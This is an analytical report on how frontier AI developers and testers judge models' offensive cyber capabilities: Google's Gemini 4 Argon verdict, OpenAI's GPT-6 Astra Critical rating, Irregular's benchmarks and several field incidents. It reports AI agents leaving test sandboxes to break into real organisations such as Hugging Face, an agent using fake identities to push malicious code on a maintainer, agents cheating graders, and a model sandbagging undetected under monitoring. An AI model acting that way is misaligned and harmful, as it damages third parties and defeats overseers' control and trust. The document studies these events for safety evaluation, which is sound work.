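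### Gemini 4 Argon: "approaching" the threshold

Although Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro, it too reached the alert threshold but not the capability threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a site that archives companies' policies.

The verdict changed with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. In the executive summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1 (quoted in thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards that Google adds before release.

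The word "approaching" is odd, because the label in the Gemini 3 Pro report is for models that might be *at* the capability threshold. Read literally, the new statement is weaker than that label and adds little. The alert threshold exists to flag models that are approaching the capability threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold in 2025.

Google's actions suggest that it meant something stronger. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google at first gave Argon only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme because of the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and planned to widen access as it improved the safeguards. Google also says it added mitigations in response to the increase in capability. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex similarly, but was clearer about which threshold it was treating the model as having reached.

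thezvi welcomed the length of the Argon report, at 217 pages, but found it frustrating, because it often gave scores without making clear what they meant. The same commentary criticises a wider trend towards "holistic" assessments, in which a developer runs many tests and then decides how the results look overall. On this view, the approach works for a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely for one that only wants to appear safe. thezvi thinks the decisions of the three major developers have seemed reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

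### Early warning or moving target

The best argument for an early alert is that safeguards take time to build, while a model's capabilities can jump between rounds of tests. If the only alert came at the capability threshold, the company would have to delay the release or ship the model with whatever protections it had. Google had considerably more notice, since about fourteen months passed between its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and the Argon report, and it had cyber mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro in between.

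A mistaken early alert does little harm, because it leads to further assessment and precautions without requiring the company to withhold the model. A low pass mark would also partly make up for under-elicitation.

The alert doesn't commit Google to much, however. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, explains that Google's "tracked" levels for some other risks trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a capability threshold. Cyber has no such level, and Google describes the safeguards it kept on Gemini 3 Pro after the cyber alert as "a precautionary measure".

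Critics can also object that a developer could keep reporting a capability threshold as "not reached" by introducing harder tests whenever a model scores well, in which case no score could ever show that the verdict was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro nearly mastered the hard challenges, and Google then based its verdict on harder ones.

The biology results in the Gemini 3 Pro report show that an alert can also disappear without any sign that the models have become less capable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for biological and similar weapons, and at first Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the capability threshold as well. Google then revised its framework, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold, even though it did better than Deep Think on one of the biology benchmarks Google reports and its score on a virology benchmark didn't change significantly. Google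 says the revised framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", which may be true.

Replacing the cyber tests was still the right decision. The old hard challenges were close to saturation, and Google says it commissioned the new set because it expected this. The new challenges are also closer to real attacks. But Google published the score of 0 out of 13 without saying what score would have changed its conclusion. If a later model solved four of the 13, Google could say that the model had reached the capability threshold or that it still failed most of the challenges, and either verdict would be consistent with the Gemini 3 Pro report.

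Argon is evidence against the most cynical version of this objection, since Google eventually stopped ruling the capability out. But if Google had published a pass mark for the 13 challenges in 2025, outsiders could now check whether it stopped at the right model or one or two models late.

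## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: testing on real software in place of proxy tasks

In its Argon report, Google said only what it could not rule out. OpenAI started from a similar position with GPT-6 Astra, but 25 days later it declared that the model had reached a capability threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September.

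Claiming that a model meets a capability threshold takes much stronger evidence than saying that this can't be ruled out. An evaluator who can't rule out a capability can leave the realism discount vague, because any remaining doubt is a reason for caution. To claim that the model has the capability, the evaluator must argue that the model's successes would carry over to the targets named in the threshold. OpenAI avoided having to make that argument for GPT-5.3-Codex by treating the model as High without claiming to have shown that it was. For Astra, OpenAI set out to make the argument and tested the model on real software.

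In August, before the final verdict, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. But a mistaken verdict would still have done harm. The version released in September refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber features at first. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

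### The replacement tests

OpenAI retired two of the three tests it had used to judge GPT-5.3-Codex, its capture-the-flag (CTF) tests and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. It does not list the third, its own Cyber Range, among the tests it retired or those it ran on Astra.

The table shows the replacement tests, with scores from the card and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is the previous flagship, which OpenAI had rated High. V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

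| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known V8 flaws into working exploits | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Do the same with 20 newer flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
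| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs behave without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses internally | 45.5% | 4.5% |

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro all test known vulnerabilities in real software. Sandbox Bench is closer to the Critical definition because all but one of its vulnerabilities were zero-days. Its targets run untrusted code, read files or filter outgoing traffic. OpenAI points out that its own systems have further layers of protection behind software like this, so a success on Sandbox Bench gets through only the first layer.

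OpenAI changed how it scored two of these tests. It says its updates to ExploitBench's scoring and infrastructure raised scores slightly. It also found that SEC-Bench Pro's public grader capped scores because it couldn't reliably trace a crash to its cause, so OpenAI had another AI agent check the cause. Under ExploitGym's own rules, a judge rejects any success that relies on a flaw other than the intended one.

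None of the cyber tests has a published pass mark. In the same card, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each of its biology tests, including several for which it says setting one is difficult. Readers can therefore see how far Astra is from Critical in biology, but not what ExploitGym score would have kept it below Critical in cybersecurity.

### Correcting a perfect score

ExploitBench gives the model a lot of help. For each of the 41 flaws, it supplies the source code, a short description, the patch that fixed the flaw, and working copies of the software before and after the fix. The model then has to build an exploit.

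*ExploitBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes a grader that runs each exploit several times under varied conditions, so an exploit that works once by luck shouldn't pass. Scores are based on 16 checks of increasing difficulty, ending with arbitrary code execution. OpenAI reports the combined result of five attempts at each flaw, and code execution in any attempt earns full credit.

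A score of 100% therefore means that Astra achieved code execution at least once in five attempts on every task. A model that had an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task would still score 100% about two-thirds of the time. Astra's true success rate is probably above 60%, because it also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

OpenAI says contamination may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra was given the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. Astra then achieved code execution through a different flaw, from 2024, that it had memorized.

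A real attacker could do the same to a computer with an outdated browser, so remembering old flaws is a capability. But the first part of the Critical definition is about zero-days, which a model can't remember because nobody has found them yet, so OpenAI was right to want a different test.

It built one from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, in 13 stable releases of Chrome. Astra scored 39.0%.

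Astra's 61-point drop should not be attributed entirely to contamination. With 20 flaws, each is worth five points, so a score of 39.0% can't be the share that Astra exploited at least once. It is presumably an average over repeated attempts, which is a stricter measure than the best of five. OpenAI also warns that some of the flaws may not allow code execution under the test's constraints, in which case no model could score 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell even further, from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination could have inflated Sol's old score too, but the simplest explanation is that the new test is much harder.

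OpenAI attributes part of Sol's fall to a limit of 300 turns per attempt, and says that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about three and a half times that figure, rather than seven times.

The correction doesn't show how inflated the 100% was, but memory of old flaws can't explain all of Astra's advantage over Sol, since its lead was 21.5 points on the old set and at least 27.5 on the new one. Astra also did far better than Sol on SRE-Bench, whose programs were private, so the models shouldn't have seen them in training.

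While working on the newer flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. This is better evidence than either percentage when judging whether Astra meets a threshold about zero-days.

### A browser and an operating system

The most important evidence for the verdict came from tests that produced no benchmark score. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra widely used, hardened software in a lab and told it to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not share ideas or steer the research.

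A human researcher who works with an AI agent usually points it at promising code and stops it from following dead ends. The test leaves out that help, so it matches the words "without human intervention" in the Critical definition. It is also harder than a real attack in which a skilled attacker uses Astra, because the attacker could help.

Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding tool, with web access and up to 64 subagents to work on parts of the task. It received the target's source code, working builds and common research tools. OpenAI hasn't named the products because some users may not have patched them yet.

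In the browser test, Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build they had given it lacked some of the production version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

According to OpenAI, Astra's exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web file. Anthropic's Firefox test had left out the sandbox.

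In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to build a local privilege escalation, an exploit that gives someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. An attacker would still need another way to get that account.

OpenAI's two descriptions of this result differ. In the September post, it says Astra found several vulnerabilities and chained them together, but in the card it says Astra found several and used one to complete the exploit. Chaining is usually harder, so the post makes the result sound somewhat more impressive.

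### What the extra twelve hours measure

The browser test directly measures a realism gap, which is rare. The same model attacked nearly the same target, first with some production protections missing and then with them in place. It needed 29 hours for the easier version and 41 hours in total for the real one, about 1.4 times as long. AISI's comparison of defended and undefended ranges was less direct because the networks also differed in other ways.

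The figure of 1.4 can't serve as a general discount, however. It comes from one browser, and it could be calculated only because Astra succeeded the second time. Other protections on other products may well stop Astra completely, which would leave no ratio to report.

The second stage also continued the first, starting with a working exploit and everything Astra had found in the first 29 hours. A fresh attempt on the official release might take less than 41 hours, because Astra wouldn't have to build one exploit and then rework it. It might take much longer if Astra spent time on flaws that the extra protections make useless.

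Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 41 hours, the run would have taken more than 2,600 agent-hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many subagents it used or what the run cost.

Most importantly, the gap is between two builds of a browser. The test had no security team to notice strange commands on the host computer, and nobody had to trick a user into opening the file.

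Still, if gaps of this size prove common, evaluators should apply only a small discount for missing browser protections. An attacker working on a private copy of the software who can wait 29 hours can almost certainly wait 41. The extra time would matter much more inside a monitored network.

Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had failed to escape a properly configured sandbox, which suggested a larger discount on benchmark scores. The two sandboxes were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But as with AISI's Zero Energy range, a protection's success against one model is weak evidence that it will stop the next.

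The experts meant to test a hardened browser and discovered only after Astra succeeded that some of the hardening was missing. If nobody had checked, OpenAI might have reported the 29-hour result as a success against the real product.

### Irregular's tests on real systems

OpenAI's expert tests are realistic but hard to repeat. Once the browser's developers fix the flaws, nobody can run quite the same test on another model. Irregular, the security firm that had also tested OpenAI's earlier models, built a benchmark to deal with this problem.

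Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on real phones, databases, online services and other software. Each challenge specifies the system, the model's starting position and the goal, such as reading a phone's messages. A hidden flag appears only if the model achieves the goal. Irregular doesn't plant a vulnerability or suggest where to look, and it keeps the system's normal defences where it can.

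The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or whether it is possible. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty from factors such as how closely researchers have already examined the software and how many flaws an attack would probably need to combine, then checks the estimates against how models actually perform.

Irregular ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark.

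| Predicted difficulty | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. The predicted difficulties were not very accurate, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard.

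This makes Astra's score of zero on the Elite challenges less informative. Even if they were no harder than the Medium ones, Astra would fail all seven about 8% of the time. They probably are harder, but seven challenges are too few to show where Astra's limit lies.

The benchmark also changes as vendors patch their software and researchers publish new flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* earlier reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. On the version used for Astra, Sol solved 15%. Irregular warns against comparing scores across versions. Comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's older score would exaggerate the improvement, making it look nearly fourfold.

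The successes varied in severity. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server, and the exploit worked on several release lines, including the latest. It also found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that let an app with permission to read text messages change or delete them. In a browser challenge, it achieved code execution, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a real attack would have needed another exploit.

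Irregular also ran its older tests. Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for Sol. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the scenarios Irregular gave it. On short tasks, Astra averaged 100% in both network attacks and vulnerability research.

The exception is evasion, the skill an intruder most needs on a monitored network. Astra averaged 52% on tasks that involve avoiding security tools, while Sol averaged 51%. Most of the OpenAI models that Irregular has tested since December 2025 have scored close to 50% on these tasks, even as their other scores rose sharply. Irregular has changed its set-up over that time, so the trend isn't precise, but Astra does not seem much better at evasion than earlier models.

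FrontierCyber may not reveal this weakness, because Irregular described penalties for triggering alarms only as a possible extension when it introduced the benchmark. Astra's 86 successes are therefore probably weak evidence about whether it could have stayed unnoticed.

Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

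### Whether the evidence meets the Critical definition

A model reaches Critical if, without help, it can either build zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met, but its summary of the verdict and its expert tests both fit the first.

The evidence supports the verdict well on autonomy and zero-days. Without research guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working exploits. Security researchers have examined such products for years, so a model that can break them can probably break much software that has received less attention. Irregular's database and phone results support this.

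The word "many" may also be easier to satisfy than it looks. Huge numbers of computers, including those in hospitals and power companies, run the same few browsers and operating systems. If "systems" means installations rather than products, one exploit could affect thousands of them.

Patching promptly doesn't always help either. In Irregular's earlier tests, Sol exploited a flaw in a sandboxed program five hours after the developers had added a fix to the public source code. The release containing the fix came four days later. Even an owner who installed every update immediately would have been exposed during that time.

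On the other hand, a browser and an operating system are only two products, which hardly count as "many". Astra failed 140 of Irregular's 226 challenges, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. OpenAI also doesn't explain how its results cover "all severity levels", and nobody tested Astra on a working hospital network or power station.

OpenAI and Irregular could both be right about hardened targets. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and OpenAI may have given Astra more time and more subagents. But if Irregular's use of the phrase is closer to the framework's meaning, then on Irregular's evidence Astra has not met the first condition.

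OpenAI also doesn't say how many targets it tested. It says that its experts supervised "several" long tests on real targets "including" a browser and an operating system, but describes only those two. Astra succeeded on both, which would be a perfect record if they were the only targets, but the claim about many systems would look much weaker if Astra had failed on eight others. The launch page makes this gap harder to notice by referring to "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems" in the plural.

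OpenAI calls all the evaluations in the card a lower bound on what Astra can do. The two successes still stand, but the failures are weaker evidence that Astra lacks a capability. OpenAI also found that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught. That isn't evidence that Astra held back on the cyber tests, but it is another reason not to treat the seven failed Elite challenges as a firm limit on its ability.

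On balance, the evidence shows that Astra can do the kind of thing the Critical definition describes. The claim that it can do so to "many" systems is an extrapolation from a few successes, but a reasonable one given how well defended the two products are. OpenAI could make the claim much easier to check, without naming any product, by publishing how many targets its experts tried and how many Astra exploited.

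## What intrusions and field trials show about the size of the discount

OpenAI described two successful attacks by Astra on hardened products but did not say how many products its experts tried. Most of the evidence about real attacks also omits the number of attempts, and without it nobody can calibrate a realism discount.

Calibrating the discount means estimating from data how often a model with a given test score succeeds against a given kind of real target. Each data point pairs a test score with a success rate on real systems, for the same model with the same tools. Whoever collects the data has to count both failed and successful attempts, and describe the targets' defences well enough for others to recognise a similar network.

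In a made-up example, one model finishes a cyber range 40% of the time and succeeds in 2 of 50 authorised attacks on monitored company networks. A stronger model finishes the range 80% of the time and succeeds in 10 of 50 attacks. If a new model finishes the range 60% of the time, an evaluator could guess that its success rate on real networks is between 4% and 20%. No single percentage discount would fit both earlier models, because the first model's success rate falls by a factor of ten on real networks and the second's by a factor of four.

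Even 50 attempts per model is a little low, since reliably telling a real success rate of 10% from one of 30% takes about 60 attempts with each model. None of the evaluators discussed so far has published data like this for networks that people are defending. Irregular's FrontierCyber provides some of what is needed because it counts failures on real software, but it doesn't seem to penalise models for setting off alarms.

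### A trial on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a calibration study. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in the computer science networks of a large research university, which contain about 8,000 machines. Each professional got a student-level account and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The researchers scored only the first ten hours of the longest agent runs.

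The researchers tested six existing agents and their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to many sub-agents. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid, a false-report rate of 18%. The GPT-5 version came seventh. Only six of its 11 findings were valid, which put its false-report rate at 45%. The professionals together made about 71 submissions, of which only two were invalid.

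The ranking rewards technically difficult findings as well as severe ones, whereas an attacker would usually prefer the easiest way in. This has little effect on the result, since the mixed version also comes second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings.

The false reports matter more for the discount because a capture-the-flag (CTF) task allows retries without penalty, so its score doesn't reflect how much such reports would hinder a real attack. On the university network, ARTEMIS sometimes reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. An attacker who relied on that report would waste time and might set off an alarm.

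For three of the set-ups, Lin and colleagues also give a score on Cybench. CyAgent is a simpler agent than ARTEMIS.

| Set-up | Cybench tasks solved | Valid findings on the network | Total points on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |

These are calibration points, though not very good ones. The two GPT-5 set-ups did about equally well on Cybench, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. But on the network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points as the other. Of the two CyAgent set-ups, the one with the lower Cybench score did slightly better on the network.

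Three single runs can't establish how test scores relate to real performance, but they suggest that a discount measured with one agent may be badly wrong for another agent running the same model. CyAgent stopped early, after less than two hours. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS improves planning and execution without adding security knowledge, so it helps on a large network and hardly at all on a short puzzle.

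The researchers also measured the effect of hints, which are one of the things that make CTFs easier than real attacks. They picked four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and had the GPT-5 version look for each one with hints of varying detail. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one when given only the name of the machine. The sample is tiny, and using only flaws that ARTEMIS had missed exaggerates the benefit of hints. Still, the results suggest that ARTEMIS could carry out attacks that it didn't try on its own.

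Realistic conditions didn't always put the agents at a disadvantage. ARTEMIS struggled with a remote-control tool that needed a graphical interface, while 80% of the professionals found a serious flaw through that tool. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because the professionals' web browsers wouldn't load its outdated login page.

The trial's main weakness is that IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The participants were also looking for vulnerabilities, not trying to complete an attack, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The trial therefore shows that AI agents can find real weaknesses in a large, professionally maintained network, but not how often they could exploit them against defenders who were trying to stop them.

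### Intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models attacked three real organisations in 2026 and gained access to their systems during CTF exercises. No one had planned the attacks. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's web application.

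Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. This fits the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) April judgement that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks, although Anthropic doesn't say how large the organisations were. The intrusions went further in one respect, because the Claude models started outside the network, whereas AISI assumed that the attacker already had access.

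The incidents are also relevant to Anthropic's concern, stated in its system card for Opus 4.6, that unsophisticated criminals could scale up attacks on poorly protected targets. A few months after that card, a newer model in the same line broke into a poorly protected company, though no one had asked it to attack a real company.

None of this gives a success rate, however. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. That figure doesn't measure capability, because in most of those runs the model presumably never tried to attack anything real. If models tried in only those six runs, the success rate was 100%. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

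The scan of 9,000 targets doesn't give a clear success rate, though it looks more promising as a denominator. Scanning a system isn't the same as trying to break into it, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 9,000 the model seriously attacked. If it had attacked them all, one success in 9,000 would be a meaningful rate to someone who could scan millions. The model also stopped after it identified the compromised company as real, so nobody knows what it would have found if it had continued.

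### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* gives a clearer count of runs. It covers a single exercise in July, in which AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

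The most serious attempts failed. In one, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

The 21% is a rate of misbehaviour, not a measure of ability, since a model that never leaves the exercise will never break into a real company, however good it is at hacking.

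OpenAI's later tests show how misleading intrusion counts could be. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI put tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack those targets instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's September post on Astra. Astra is much better at attacking than Sol, but someone who ranked the models by how often they accidentally attacked real systems could easily conclude the opposite.

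### How hardened was Hugging Face?

The most serious intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym when they got out of their isolated environment and went looking for solutions to their tasks.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level or similar access to several clusters of machines.

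OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". If that is right, the breach is field evidence about the class of target named in OpenAI's capability thresholds.

This description has some merit. The agents found and used previously unknown vulnerabilities, so patching alone would not have kept them out. Hugging Face also had working monitoring, unlike most cyber ranges.

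But the agents also used Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the public internet. The newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* mentions "ordinary misconfigurations" inside the company's systems too. The agents launched part of the attack from an application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the platform itself was not compromised, but that a customer had left an opening that let anyone on the internet run code.

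Hugging Face was clearly better defended than AISI's undefended range, but it had left keys on the internet, which an expert asked to design a "hardened" network would not have done.

Real networks often contain mistakes like this, though. OpenAI removed one from its own cyber range after GPT-5.3-Codex exploited it, but the breach suggests that removing every accidental weakness can make a test network harder to attack than a real one.

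The breach also makes failed tests less reassuring, because agents that were stuck on a benchmark broke into a real company instead. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they used to coordinate.

Many of those tasks may be impossible, so failing them isn't good evidence of weakness. But the agents were free to choose another route, as any attacker would be, and the benchmark doesn't measure how good they are at choosing one.

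A calibration study needs reliable test scores as well as a reliable record of real attacks, and the incident casts some doubt even on the scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, and that the company's grader didn't check whether they had used the intended flaw. Unless OpenAI removed such runs, they would have counted as successes.

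### Whether OpenAI's High verdict was too low

On 7 August, after the breach, OpenAI repeated its High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol and said Astra had not been involved. Sol played a fairly small part in the breach, so the breach does not prove that Sol should have been rated Critical.

An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to Sol, but trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended for release. Sol agents checked exposed credentials, copied some private data and repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out. One of them also tried to extend its access, but the system blocked the attempt.

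That is decent evidence that Sol can carry out parts of a real intrusion, but weak evidence that it can devise a new attack on a hardened target by itself, which the second part of the Critical definition requires. Sol's later failure on AISI's Zero Energy range also fits a rating below Critical.

If Hugging Face was as hardened as OpenAI says, the research model and its many copies devised an end-to-end attack on a hardened target without being told to attack it. That is close to the wording of the Critical definition. OpenAI can't easily call the target "hardened" to describe how serious the breach was and also treat Astra, in September, as its first clear sign of Critical capability. The two positions could be consistent if the definition applies to one model and not to hundreds of agents working together, but OpenAI's wording doesn't settle whether it does.

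It is hard to calculate a success rate from the breach because so many agents took part. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident independently, reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The attack could count as about 700 attempts or as a single attempt by a group.

If 700 agents had each worked independently with a 0.5% chance of getting in, there would have been about a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. The company would therefore almost certainly have been breached even if the realism discount for a single agent were very large. The real agents also shared what they found, so this calculation probably understates what a group of modestly capable agents can do.

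### How the defenders responded

Active defenders are the biggest thing missing from the tests, so what real defenders did in these cases is worth looking at.

| Defender | What happened |
|---|---|
| Organisations that Claude models breached | The two that Anthropic reached first had not noticed |
| Python's public package registry | Automatically removed the malicious package, after about an hour and 15 installations |
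| Open-source maintainer | Refused the malicious code |
| Hugging Face | Caught the intrusion with its own monitoring, though agents still gained administrator-level access |
| OpenAI | Investigated an alert on 27 June but let the test continue; shut the tests down after another alert on 19 July |

OpenAI is an unusual case because its staff knew that the activity came from one of their own tests, so they had less reason to treat it as an attack. The other cases suggest that defenders vary too much for a single detection rate to mean much. One careful person stopped the attack on the open-source project, while at least two organisations didn't notice that anyone had broken in.

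Hugging Face apparently did what a competent company should, but detecting an intrusion helps much less if the intruder can get administrator access in half a day. An evaluator who assumes that monitoring will stop a model has to ask whether anyone would respond in time.

These cases almost certainly make defenders look less effective than they are, because an agent that a firewall blocked on its first attempt might not appear in any report.

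### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Accidental intrusions show what models did without a human attacker. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case of deliberate misuse. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

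Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

This is the only case with a rough number of deliberately chosen targets, but Anthropic didn't give an exact number of successes. Two successes out of thirty would be about 7%, and five would be about 17%. Either figure would describe Claude working with skilled operators, who picked the targets and checked the results, so it would be more relevant to a threshold about uplift, such as Google's, than to one about autonomous attacks.

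The 80 to 90% figure doesn't mean the attacks became that much cheaper, because the remaining decisions may have needed the most expensive people. It also doesn't show that the group would have failed without Claude.

The mistakes are probably the most useful part for calibration because they match the field trial, in which ARTEMIS also reported failed logins as successful. The same weakness appears in two very different sources, and it is a reason to discount CTF scores, since a CTF grader rejects false claims automatically.

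Lin and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from reports of misuse. They note that leading models scored about 50% or less on several cyber benchmarks in 2025 even though attackers were using AI successfully, and take this as a sign that the benchmarks miss important parts of real attacks. That may be true, but their argument doesn't show it, because a model with a 1% success rate would still produce many successful attacks if enough people used it.

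### More vulnerabilities, and more money to find them

Counts of newly disclosed vulnerabilities have the advantage of coming from public records rather than a developer's own investigation. Epoch AI looked at such counts for 21 notable organisations after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. Disclosures of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

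Spending on the search probably rose sharply too, as Epoch AI warns, so the missing denominator here is money or hours of searching.

Comparing these organisations with similar ones that had spent the same amount on an earlier model would show what Mythos Preview added. Epoch AI instead has reports from partners, which are encouraging but hard to interpret. For example, Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it was talking about OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's.

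The startup AISLE has also claimed that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw when shown the right code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview, but it is a reason not to credit the whole increase to one model.

Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of the size of the realism discount, because companies were searching their own software, usually with the source code and the help of the people who wrote it. An attacker also has to exploit a flaw before the owner fixes it. If companies patch quickly, a rise in disclosures could even make attacks harder.

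### What has changed since

The organisations involved chose which cases to look for and which to publish, so the known cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and then found intrusions going back to April. On 4 August, the day AISI disclosed its incident, a second testing organisation also reported cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Because people also started looking in July, the timing of these reports does not show that models suddenly became more dangerous that month.

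Google's records of attempted misuse have the opposite problem, because they contain thousands of attempts and hardly any outcomes.

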